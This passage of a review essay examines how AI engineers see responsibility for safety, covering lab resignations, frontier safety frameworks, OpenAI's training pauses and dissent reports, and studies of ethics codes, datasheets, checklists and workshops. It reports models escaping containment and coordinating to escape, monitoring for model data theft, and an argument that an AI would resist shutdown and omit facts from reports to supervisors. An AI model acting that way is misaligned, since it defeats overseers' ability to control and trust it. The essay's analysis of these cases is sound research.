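Leike's posts are better evidence about the company's leaders, who allocate computing power, than about his fellow engineers. He wrote that he had disagreed with those leaders over priorities "for quite some time", but not that colleagues looked down on his team. The closest he came was an appeal to OpenAI's staff, quoted by Goldman and Kahn, to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" and a statement that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. He evidently thought ordinary employees needed to change their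 attitudes and had some power to change the company.

Ilya Sutskever, who led the same team with Leike and announced his departure the same week, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Farewell messages are often diplomatic, so this doesn't refute Leike, but anyone who relies on Leike's parting account of the dispute should also consider Sutskever's message.

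Nobody has measured the prestige of capability work inside a frontier lab. Sun's impression was that technical safety research had kept its standing, even though investors use "doomer" as an insult. Records of pay, promotions and computing power would allow a fairer test than resignation posts, and so would a survey asking engineers which team they would join if every team paid the same.

OpenAI has since changed some of the incentives. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and gets rewards for success) continues. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to 卜's summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*,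 the senior leader of a training run would answer directly for its safety case and for any incident, and this would count in that person's performance review.

This would make safety part of the job for someone whose main task is making models more capable. It also resembles Thompson's proposal to name the people who must oversee an organisation's weak points. But engineers can treat even a compulsory document as a chore, as Widder and Nafus found with model cards.

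### Speaking up, on paper and in public

The most systematic evidence about the labs comes from their own documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 AI developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

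On risk culture, eight of the 12 developers scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly for holding regular safety drills and interviewing its engineers about early signs of risk. Even a score of 50% may require little. Anthropic's reflected compulsory training in information security, and xAI got the same score for stating that it might survey employees about important developments they expected in AI.

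The scores for speaking up varied more. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each received 90%, and xAI and Microsoft each received 75%. Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations of its policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned the executive in charge of the policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. OpenAI scored 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but did not commit to protecting people from retaliation. Most of the others scored 10% or lower.

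Stelling and colleagues stress that they rated documents rather than conduct. A careless company with a well-drafted policy could outscore a careful one that writes little down. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. SaferAI, the group behind the assessment, also helped to write G42's policy, which received one of the two highest scores for speaking up. The scores reflect what managers were willing to promise in writing, not whether an engineer at NVIDIA has ever taken part in a drill or whether an engineer at a company that scored zero reports anomalies.

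People's public statements are slightly better evidence of what they believe. Mrinank Sharma led the safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026, when he resigned with a letter that Hawley (2026) reproduces in *A 'World in Peril'*. News coverage focused on his warning that "the world is in peril", which he attributed in the letter to a series of connected crises, including AI. He praised his colleagues for their kindness and their "willingness to make difficult decisions", and planned to explore a degree in poetry.

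But he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not describe the pressures or name a decision they had affected. The letter describes people who care about safety and feel pulled away from it, and nothing in it suggests that they thought safety was somebody else's job.

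Another Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, was blunter when he resigned in September 2026, accusing the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The response from people still at Anthropic is more informative than his resignation. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon's claim. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. A second safety researcher called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

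Current employees do not usually contradict their employer in this way, so Anthropic's staff, or at least its senior safety researchers, apparently feel free to speak. The post is better evidence of that freedom than a promise in a policy, but it makes general statements about the future and comes from people whose job is to think about danger. The engineers at Morton Thiokol had to object to a specific launch, the night before, to managers whose main customer wanted to fly. A public post about extinction doesn't show whether a junior engineer would object to a specific training run in the same way.

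### Who can stop a model

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Stelling and colleagues note that top leadership can also decide without the advisory group. The framework makes leaders responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the risks that remain.

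An engineer who reads this could reasonably conclude that stopping a release is not part of the job. This division of labour is defensible, because someone must decide and leaders are easier to hold to account than a large group of employees. But it puts the engineer in the same position as the engineers at Morton Thiokol, who could advise against a launch but not prevent it. The outcome then depends heavily on whether an engineer with doubts must prove that a release is dangerous or the company must prove that it is safe.

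In August 2026, OpenAI shifted the burden of proof for some of its training onto staff who want to continue after a serious security alert. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It also described a new monitoring system that searches models' activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. A likely violation of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

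Under the alert rule, doubt is enough to stop a training run, as it was not for the Challenger launch. Nobody has to be brave, because the company expects people to pause when they are unsure. The research team gets the alert too, so its engineers can't treat stopping as purely a job for safety staff.

The rule could still gradually weaken in the way Vaughan described. Suppose a team receives 100 alerts and the first 99 turn out to be harmless. Each false alarm takes time and makes the next alert look harmless too, so by the hundredth the team may need very little evidence to call it conclusively false. Safe returns had a similar effect at NASA.

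Weeks later, on 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filtering of internet traffic and escaped from a restricted training environment, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training again, until 1 October.

The guidelines the company published during this second pause would add more formal ways to disagree. A member of another team would look for flaws in the safety case and write a "dissent report", and the people running the training would have to reply. Several senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and each could veto the run, 卜 reports. Assigning someone to object is a sensible answer to the fear of being difficult, because finding a flaw then counts as doing the job well. Still, the critic works for the same company and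 may later have to collaborate with the training team. Only senior leaders could veto a run, so an engineer outside that group would still have to persuade one of them.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. A company that checks a model only before public release will miss harm that occurs during testing, as it did in July.

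If OpenAI's account is accurate, its managers have shown that they will accept delay. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. These accounts don't show who wanted the pauses. Engineers may have demanded them, resented them, or learned of them from an announcement. OpenAI also had other reasons to act after a public security breach, and Goryachev describes a company preparing to sell shares.

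Any employee can now flag a suspected incident for possible disclosure, and one who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. That right covers what the company publishes, not whether a run continues. The number of reports would be more informative than the existence of the procedure. If only safety researchers file them, other engineers probably still see safety as a specialist's job.

### What an observer would need

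Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that OpenAI's employees made safety decisions at every step of the July incident. They chose how to test a model whose abilities they did not know, and whether to supervise it. They decided what to do when they discovered models coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume. An engineer's view of the job would have mattered to each decision, but outsiders don't know how the people involved saw these decisions.

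Field and colleagues' study and Sun's reporting can't fill this gap because they are based on conversations rather than observation. Vaughan didn't observe NASA's decision to launch Challenger either, but a government commission had questioned the people involved, and she could read the documents at the National Archives. Private AI labs have no duty to give sociologists similar access to their files.

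A useful study would take at least several months, long enough to follow a major training run from planning to the model's release. The researcher would need to attend ordinary engineering meetings as well as safety reviews, and to read alert logs and internal messages. Junior staff would need to be able to talk without their managers learning who said what. The company could check a draft for trade secrets and security risks but could not veto its conclusions.

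Labs have some good reasons to refuse ethnographers access. An observer could leak details of a model worth billions of dollars or expose a weakness before anyone had fixed it, and lawyers would worry about notes that a court might demand. Partial access would still help, since Gusterson learned a great deal about Livermore's weapons designers without entering the classified areas. OpenAI's guidelines would already let auditors see enough to verify a safety case, so the company accepts in principle that outsiders may examine such records. An ethnographer with the same access could follow a single alert from when it reached the research team and note who thought they were responsible for it.

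## What codes, training, documentation and workshops have changed

OpenAI's safety cases and dissent reports are meant to change engineers' conduct by changing what the company asks of them. Professional bodies, universities and other companies have tried codes of ethics, courses, workshops, checklists and dataset descriptions. Any of these might make engineers more aware of a harm, change what they say they would do about it, or change what they do.

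Changes in what engineers know or intend need not change what they do. In the X-ray example, the machine learning engineer could learn on a course that models often fail on older machines and say in a survey that she would always test for this, but still skip the test when the release is two days away. Most of the evidence concerns awareness and intentions, which are easier to measure than conduct.

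### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. To test whether the code affects such decisions, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

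Everyone then considered the same 11 scenarios, mostly taken from real dilemmas developers had posted online. In one, a developer had to choose between staying late at the office and copying the data to a personal drive to finish at home. Participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In a statement from NC State (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill still called it admirable to maintain a code, but asked what the computing profession can do to promote ethical behavior.

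This doesn't show that codes are useless, because both groups had read that their company cared about ethics, and the experiment tested only what the ACM code adds to such a statement. The experiment was also too small to detect a moderate effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the code would have had to shift answers by about 27 percentage points to give an 80% chance of detecting the effect, if opinion was evenly divided. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular action, compared with 50% of those who did not, and even that gap was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing 11 scenarios.

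A private questionnaire also can't measure one of the main uses of a code, giving an employee a respectable reason to refuse an order. McNamara and colleagues mention this benefit. Measuring it would require studying real disputes between engineers and their managers.

Román Almánzar and colleagues used a text about a programmer's role that appeared to change intentions, at least among the less egalitarian programmers. It described what experts thought a programmer's job was, whereas the ACM code lists principles for the whole profession. McNamara and colleagues also cite a 1996 study in which codes did little to stop information systems staff from misusing computers, while people's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. Together these results suggest that engineers need to be told that a duty is theirs, and that a list of principles may not make that clear, but they can't establish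 this because the studies examined different questions.

One of the 11 scenarios resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Forty-two of the 105 professionals and 12 of the 63 students said they would write software to evade a test. Nineteen students later mentioned the scandal, and none of them had said they would write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that engineers might decide better if they connected their choices with notorious cases. But the study did not randomly assign students to learn about Volkswagen, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Sorenson's robotics engineers also responded to real stories, which helped them recognise ethical issues but did not make them feel responsible.

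### Information about a dataset

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Karen Boyd (not the Boyd who wrote with Barocas) tested whether reading a datasheet would help engineers notice ethical problems in data they had never seen before. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it and how, which people appear in it, and what it is suitable for.

Boyd gave 23 people who worked with machine learning, some of them students, the same assignment. A chain of jewellery shops wanted to detect faces in its security footage, then identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 training photographs, which Boyd had deliberately chosen so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. This would probably make the system less accurate for women and for people who did not appear to be white. Eleven participants,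 chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All of them spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud as they explored the material, without knowing that Boyd was interested in ethics. She then interviewed them and asked about ethical or legal issues only at the end.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. The gap is large, but the groups are so small that chance alone would produce one at least this large in favour of datasheets about 15% of the time, even if datasheets made no difference. According to the abstract, engineers with datasheets also noticed issues earlier, but Boyd found the moment of noticing too hard to pin down and did not report the timings. The result is weak evidence, but promising enough to justify a bigger experiment.

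The recordings show more clearly how a datasheet can lead engineers to notice ethical problems. One participant read much of it impatiently, saying "don't care" about one section, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed how using the photographs would affect the people in them. Nobody had, and the participant said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," and began to think "beyond the immediate task at hand". Other engineers noticed a problem while reading purely technical information, such as how the collectors had sampled the images. However, the datasheet did contain strong hints, stating that the data came from a mostly white and male source and that the people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to the use of their images.

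All but one of the 23 engineers named an ethical issue by the end of the interview. The one who didn't had a datasheet but never opened it. So most of those who said nothing while they worked could recognise a problem, and probably did not think mentioning it was part of the assignment. Boyd concludes that a company might achieve a good deal just by asking engineers about ethics from time to time. She suggests asking at irregular intervals, because people may learn to answer "no" automatically if the question becomes routine.

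Engineers who noticed a problem did not always respond to it well. Those who wanted a more balanced set of faces disagreed about what the balance should be. Some wanted equal numbers from each group, others wanted to match the shops' customers, and one suggested matching the population of criminals. The engineer who suggested this had raised more ethical issues than anyone else, including bias in police data. Another planned to automatically darken the skin in photographs of white people. A third considered doing the same but decided it was "probably not a great idea" because facial features differ too. Engineers who are aware of bias may therefore still need a specialist.

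The timing may also have affected the result. Boyd held the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when racial bias and policing were constantly in the news. Face recognition was already the best-known example of biased AI. A datasheet might help more with a less familiar problem, since engineers could rely less on what they already knew, or it might help less because they would not see why the information mattered.

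In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at a large technology company answered datasheet questions about their own data. They did not connect the questions with responsible AI, even though that was a main reason for asking them. People who treat a datasheet as paperwork are likely to leave out details that would make a reader uncomfortable. The engineers in Boyd's study, by contrast, had a thorough datasheet that a researcher had prepared for them.

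### Checklists

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. They interviewed 14 people about current practice, drafted a checklist and revised it through two rounds of workshops. Participants marked which steps would be easy or hard for their team and responded to drawings of how a company might use the checklist.

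Many practitioners wanted a checklist because fairness depended on individuals who were willing to annoy their colleagues. "There's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something," one explained, so the only way to raise an issue was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Another wanted anyone to be able to stop a release without being seen as a troublemaker. If a checklist requires the team to discuss who might be harmed, an engineer who brings it up is only following the procedure. A checklist might help people who are already concerned but afraid to speak, even if it teaches them nothing new.

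Practitioners said a checklist would be useful only if it fitted the way they already worked. Most existing checklists were organised by principle, such as privacy or fairness. Practitioners preferred one organised by stage of development, with questions at points where the team already paused. They also asked for worked examples and the freedom to adapt the list to their own product. Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied that adaptation in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, because general-purpose resources often lack the detail a particular team needs.

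Support from senior leaders also mattered. One participant recalled a chief technology officer telling staff to think about ethics, "and that was magic". Without such support, people expected work with a deadline to take priority over the checklist. "I get paid to go fast," said one software engineer, who feared that competitors would overtake a company that spent three years on a product.

The main worry was that teams would tick the boxes on a checklist without thinking. One participant remembered people completing security checklists and then assuming they were safe, "and they were not good." Another warned that teams could easily game any item about whether they had met a numerical target. Madaio and colleagues therefore avoided such targets and wrote items that call for discussion. The first item is to scrutinise the whole idea for the system, considering which groups it might harm and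 how.

A checklist can fail even when every item on it is sensible. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots skipped items or ran them together when they seemed redundant. Manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and talked about risks that nobody could list in advance. Madaio and colleagues think this is the better model for AI, though they acknowledge there is little research on how well it works.

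They did not test their own checklist's effects either. The participants had volunteered to help design it and were describing a tool they hoped would help. A fair test would give the checklist to some product teams and not others, then compare the problems each group found and fixed before release, because counting completed checklists would show only that people had filled them in.

### Ethics courses and training at work

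University ethics teaching reaches people before they have a product to defend, but it often gets little time. A 2020 analysis of nearly 200 university courses on AI and machine learning found that only 12% mentioned an ethics topic on the syllabus, usually scheduled for the last few weeks, "as time allows". *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) cites this analysis, along with studies in which scenarios and case studies appear to help students recognise the social effects of AI. Recognising harms is easier to teach than responding to them. Many of the master's students Cech interviewed could already name harms but did not feel equipped to respond.

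Madaio and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 people who had created training in responsible AI. Most practitioners had taught themselves on the job by searching company websites, asking colleagues, reading books or following people on social media. Many worried whether the information was reliable. An employee who didn't know that the company used the phrase "responsible AI" might never find its courses. Self-teaching also favours people who are already interested, so it is unlikely to reach engineers who think ethics is someone else's job.

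The formal training mostly covered measurement and procedure, such as comparing a model's error rates between groups or completing the company's review process. Educators chose these subjects partly because they were familiar to engineers and partly because they were easy to grade. One educator had students reproduce a method for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. The educator feared the students would conclude that "we can solve gender bias by just doing some linear algebra", but also thought that without the exercise they might not care about the subject at all.

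A course like this could improve engineers' technical work but still reinforce the technical/social divide if they finish it believing that a good score is enough.

Educators wanted to teach harder skills, such as how to disagree with a colleague about values or take a concern to a manager, and found these easier to teach in small groups with a live instructor. Companies preferred lessons that thousands of employees could take alone, and educators described pressure to keep exercises under an hour or reduce a subject to a five-minute video. Learners often wanted something quick too. Many asked for precise instructions for passing the company's review, while their teachers wanted them to learn to judge cases that no instruction covers.

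The study provides little evidence of what the training achieved. Educators could check whether someone had calculated an error rate correctly, but relied on course evaluations and testimonials for everything else. At one company, employees told an educator that they knew there were AI principles but could not name any. Even if training taught everyone to recite the principles, it would not show whether anyone applied them.

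### One conversation about advanced AI

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the technology. Ninety-two had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, the largest machine learning conferences, and the other five were recommended to Gates. Gates wanted to learn what researchers thought about the dangers of advanced AI, but also gave them arguments for worrying about those dangers, so the interviews also served as an intervention.

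Gates first asked whether and when AI would be able to do all the jobs that people do now. Gates then presented two arguments about an imaginary AI chief executive. The first was that people can't yet translate everything they want into a goal a machine can pursue, so a system told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone might do something its designers never intended. The second was that such a system would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve its goal once off. It might, for example, leave awkward facts out of a memo to the people supervising it. Gates asked what the researchers thought of each argument and, in many interviews, whether they would work on alignment.

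About five months later, Gates emailed 86 of them with follow-up questions, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action at work. These figures are surprisingly high for a single conversation with a stranger, but they also suggest that a change in belief often doesn't lead to a change in behaviour.

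Both figures rely on researchers' yes-or-no answers to the person who had interviewed them. Some researchers may have said yes to be kind, and reading one article could count as a new action. There was no comparison group, so some might have changed their minds over those months anyway. A lasting effect on beliefs doesn't necessarily mean more concern. Among researchers who had accepted the argument about unintended goals at some point in the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of that 60% may have come to take the danger more seriously, while others may only have found the subject interesting.

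Researchers' stated interest in alignment work was a poor predictor of what they did after the interview. Of the 55 with a recorded answer, 13 were potentially interested. Eleven of those 13 answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. The 12 people who reported one had all either declined alignment work or had no recorded answer about it. The numbers are small, but they are a good reason not to treat stated interest as evidence of what people will do.

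Some who declined felt the problem was not theirs to address, because they had other interests, skills and research priorities, or did not work closely enough with the most advanced systems to contribute. Others wanted to see examples of the danger in existing AI before changing direction. These can be good reasons. A specialist in medical imaging may do more good by improving scans than by starting again in a field where she has no training.

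Many researchers also assumed that AI companies, governments or society in general had the problem under control or would in time. This assumption is easier to check than a person's own suitability, because people can find out how many others work on the problem and what rules exist. It resembles the product managers' belief that another team had already approved a release. But when Gates asked 41 of the researchers how they would like other AI researchers' attitudes to change, 18 said that people should care more about ethics or safety.

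Gates did not ask every question in every interview, and tended to skip the one about alignment work with people who had rejected the arguments, so the 13 in 55 probably overstates the whole group's interest. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, without systematic checks. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. Far fewer AI researchers would now be hearing these arguments for the first time, so repeating the interviews might change fewer minds.

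### Workshops for whole teams

Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* that companies should work with whole teams, because a researcher who changes her mind after a conversation still has to persuade her colleagues. They describe a programme of workshops at Google, where most of them worked, based on moral imagination. By this they mean the ability to see that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other ways of looking at it.

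Their case for it begins with how large technology companies make decisions. Small teams choose which problems to solve and how, then take their recommendations to executives. Company review boards usually see a project late, after teams have made many choices in ordinary meetings. Training individuals doesn't help much in those meetings, because someone who leaves a course with a new concern may lack the confidence to raise it or a vocabulary shared with colleagues. Everyone on a team may have doubts but keep quiet because they wrongly think the others have none.

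The workshops aim to make teams better at noticing moral issues, reasoning about them and committing to act. Lange and colleagues call the intended result a "role obligation shift", in which engineers come to see thinking about the moral effects of their work as part of their job. Of the interventions covered here, the workshops most directly target the attitude Widder and Nafus found, that harm is for someone outside the team to deal with.

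Google had held more than 50 workshops by the time of Lange and colleagues' paper, but this figure shows only that teams attended. Lange and colleagues say their case is conceptual and that they were studying the programme's effectiveness separately. Several of them created or ran the workshops, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing. Evaluators could ask teams before and after a workshop which harms they consider their responsibility, then review the teams' design documents six months later.

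The argument also assumes that teams have considerable freedom. Many teams at Google may have had it. But the engineer who wanted to switch off location tracking after working hours had already imagined the workers' point of view, and his manager still rejected the change. A workshop could do little for him unless his manager also attended and had some reason to listen.

### A card game and the license to critique

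Having a manager in the room may make people more cautious. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what gives team members a "license to critique", the sense that they may raise a concern even if no company guideline mentions it. They worried that guidelines can narrow discussion. If a company defines AI ethics as fairness, accountability and transparency, an employee who objects to the product's purpose may seem off topic. They cite a satirical paper about a system that meets all three standards while turning old people into "high-nutrient slurry".

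Researchers asked 16 people, in three company teams and one group of activists, to play a game called *What Could Go Wrong?* One card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players add cards that might cause trouble for it, such as a blind user or a plague of locusts, and discuss what would happen. Each group played for 90 minutes. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players separately and asked how the game compared with their team's usual discussions of ethics.

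The game broadened the conversation because nobody had to defend a real product or delay a real launch. Widder and colleagues concluded that, for the same reason, it was unlikely to change products directly. In ordinary meetings, people's willingness to criticise depended on who held power in the group and what they believed was within "scope", and playing the game changed neither. But players could discover which colleagues shared their doubts, and might later act together. Members of the team that stalled the garment-worker project already knew they shared doubts.

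All four groups had discussed AI ethics before, and many other teams refused to take part because their work was too sensitive. The study therefore can't show how the game would work in teams that never discuss ethics, or in teams with more sensitive work.

These findings complicate the case for checklists. A checklist can protect an engineer who raises an item on it, but may make it harder to raise anything else. For example, a fairness checklist would help an engineer worried about unequal error rates, but a colleague who thought the company shouldn't track workers at all might be told that the team had already completed its ethics review. An item about the purpose of the whole system, like the first one on Madaio and colleagues' list, reduces this risk if the team is really free to answer that the purpose is wrong.

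### An outsider in the laboratory

Some researchers have tried to influence technical decisions by joining the people who make them. Katie Shilton spent a long period with a university laboratory in Los Angeles that was designing mobile phone software to collect data about people's movements and habits. She observed the engineers, took part in design meetings and argued for values such as privacy.

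In *Values Levers* (2013), Shilton used the term "values levers" for everyday practices that opened up discussions of ethics and helped the team agree on values as design requirements. In one of these practices, engineers tested the software on themselves. A designer who sees a map of his own week, including places he would rather not discuss, has a strong reason to ask who else can see it and how long the system keeps it. Working with people from other disciplines and having a colleague whose role was to speak up for privacy had a similar effect. The engineers came to treat limits on collecting and keeping data as technical problems worth solving, and designed features to give users more control.

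The body-scanning team in Widder and Nafus's study took much the same approach when they scanned themselves and then changed the design. In both cases, engineers encountered a consequence during their normal work, early enough to act on it, and did not have to stop thinking like engineers.

Erik Fisher developed a more structured method in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, where he worked alongside researchers in nanotechnology. He and his colleagues called it "midstream modulation" because it acts on research under way, between the decision to fund the work and the regulation of its products. It became the basis of socio-technical integration research, a programme that placed young social scientists and humanities scholars in about twenty laboratories in several countries, typically for twelve weeks. Lange and colleagues describe midstream modulation as similar in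 spirit to their own workshops.

The visitor meets a scientist regularly to discuss a decision the scientist is currently making. They discuss the problem or opportunity that has come up, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the possible results of each. At first the answers mostly describe what the scientist would have done anyway. With repetition, scientists may notice social considerations that were already influencing their choices, and may then begin to use them deliberately. For instance, a question about how to dispose of a material can lead a scientist to choose between alternatives instead of following habit.

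Fisher and others reported that such conversations led to changes in experiments, safety practices and the handling of waste. Changes in conduct are more valuable evidence than questionnaire answers, but the visitors and their hosts reported most of these, and a visitor who has spent months in a laboratory naturally hopes to have made a difference. The laboratories had also agreed to take part, and most did not work on AI.

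The method depends on asking engineers about their decisions because moral discussion is seldom explicit. Researchers on another engineering-laboratory project found ethical deliberation hard to spot. Someone who waits for engineers to bring up ethics may wait for weeks and miss choices like the one about the signal lights on Sorenson's robot.

An embedded outsider is expensive, and the effect may last only as long as the person stays. University scientists can also change an experiment more freely than a company team can change a product it has promised to a customer. But unlike ordinary training, the approach concerns decisions the engineer is actually making and continues long enough to become a habit. A company could test it by placing a social scientist with a random half of a group of similar teams. Someone who didn't know which teams had the social scientist could then compare the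 teams' design changes.

### The results side by side

| Intervention | Design | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code of ethics | McNamara and colleagues: 168 people, random assignment | Stated intention | No significant difference |
| Datasheet | Boyd: 23 people, random assignment | Awareness | 7 of 11 raised an issue unprompted, against 4 of 12 without a datasheet |
| Fairness checklist | Madaio and colleagues: interviews and workshops with 48 people | Opinions about checklists | Participants hoped for support and feared box-ticking; effect not tested |
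| Training at work | Madaio and colleagues: interviews with 40 people | Experience of learning and teaching | Mostly measurement and procedure; effect not tested |
| Conversation about advanced AI | Gates: 97 interviews, 82 follow-up replies, no comparison group | Self-reported beliefs and conduct | 51% reported a lasting effect, 15% a new action |
| Moral Imagination workshops | Lange and colleagues: account of more than 50 workshops | None | Effect not tested |
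| Card game | Widder and colleagues: four groups, 16 people | Discussion | Broader conversation; change to products unlikely |
| Outsider in the laboratory | Shilton, Fisher and others: long participation, no comparison group | Conduct, mostly as participants reported it | Some changes to designs, experiments and safety practices |

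## What law, publication rules and employee protest have changed

Laws, publication rules and organised protest change the consequences for an engineer or employer of ignoring a harm, whereas courses, datasheets and workshops are meant to change how engineers see it. Changing the consequences can affect people who have no interest in ethics, but it is harder to tell how it affects anyone's sense of responsibility. An engineer who deletes old records because the company might otherwise be fined may or may not think he owes it to the people in them.

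### How privacy became a routine task

Privacy is the clearest example of law changing engineers' work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. An engineer building an app that records where people go might once have wondered whether it was right to keep those records for years. Under the GDPR, her company must have a legal basis for collecting them, state its purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete the records when it no longer needs them. If the tracking is likely to put people at high risk, the company must also write an impact assessment before it starts. A manager can plan each of these tasks and assign it to a named person. Fines for the most serious violations can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

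According to Deng and colleagues, privacy was the main concern practitioners raised in studies published between 2019 and 2022, and they often cited the GDPR or California's privacy law. Many did not yet see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. All four papers in the review that compared how practitioners ranked concerns found privacy at the top. Fairness and transparency ranked high in two of them and lower in the other two.

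Regional differences also suggest that law affects practitioners' awareness of responsible AI. Europeans were consistently more aware, and those in countries such as Germany, Italy and Finland often attributed this to the GDPR. Americans and Britons more often became aware through company policies and public discussion. Australians cited their government's AI ethics principles, which are voluntary, so official guidance can attract attention even without penalties. Several studies found Asian practitioners enthusiastic about technical progress and less concerned about its risks, though the review contains few studies of them.

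Law alone doesn't explain Britain's place in the regional comparison. Deng and colleagues group British practitioners with Americans, even though the GDPR applied in Britain too and Britain kept its main rules after leaving the EU. They also mention Germany's works councils, which give employees a voice in company decisions, and Norway's tradition of designing technology with its users. Countries with such customs may be more likely both to pass strict laws and to produce engineers who think about the people affected, so the comparison can't separate the effect of law from that of custom.

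### Responsible or only compliant

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* concludes that regulation forces developers to deal with ethical issues and makes them more aware of those issues. It supports this with an interview with a medical developer whose team thought about ethics less because regulation had already settled so much. The interview supports only the first claim, and it shows how awareness of a rule can differ from a sense of responsibility.

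People can think less about an issue and still act responsibly. A driver who stops at a red light out of habit protects pedestrians as well as one who thinks about them each time. But habit helps little when no rule covers a harm, or when following the procedure no longer protects anyone. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) cites legal scholar Ari Waldman's research on privacy professionals, whose practices were often "symbolic or ritualistic". Their companies complied superficially with the rules but did not meaningfully protect consumers.

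To prevent the same outcome in responsible AI, Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found, since a company can complete a fixed template without changing anything. This requirement would at least make engineers notice the trade-offs they have to explain.

Legal duties don't give engineers the skills to meet them either. A 2023 study in the review found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about any one person. Privacy rules can also interfere with other safeguards. Every study of health-care AI in the review found that developers had trouble sharing data with clinicians because of privacy and compliance limits, even though clinicians could have helped to check the systems. An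 engineer who understands the purpose of privacy, rather than seeing it only as a prohibition, has a reason to look for a lawful way to involve clinicians instead of giving up.

According to Deng and colleagues, a law is most useful to engineers in arguments with managers at companies with established legal and compliance departments. Companies also start writing policies and creating positions when they expect a law, which gives engineers some support before it takes effect. That support could weaken if the law seems less likely to arrive.

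### The same questions, a few years apart

Repeat interviews can help test whether law and public pressure change how practitioners see their work. For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (2025), Emmanuelle Vaast conducted 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. She studied "moral ambivalence", the difficulty of deciding what to do when there are reasonable arguments on both sides. According to Deng and colleagues, the 26 people interviewed in both rounds had seen a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

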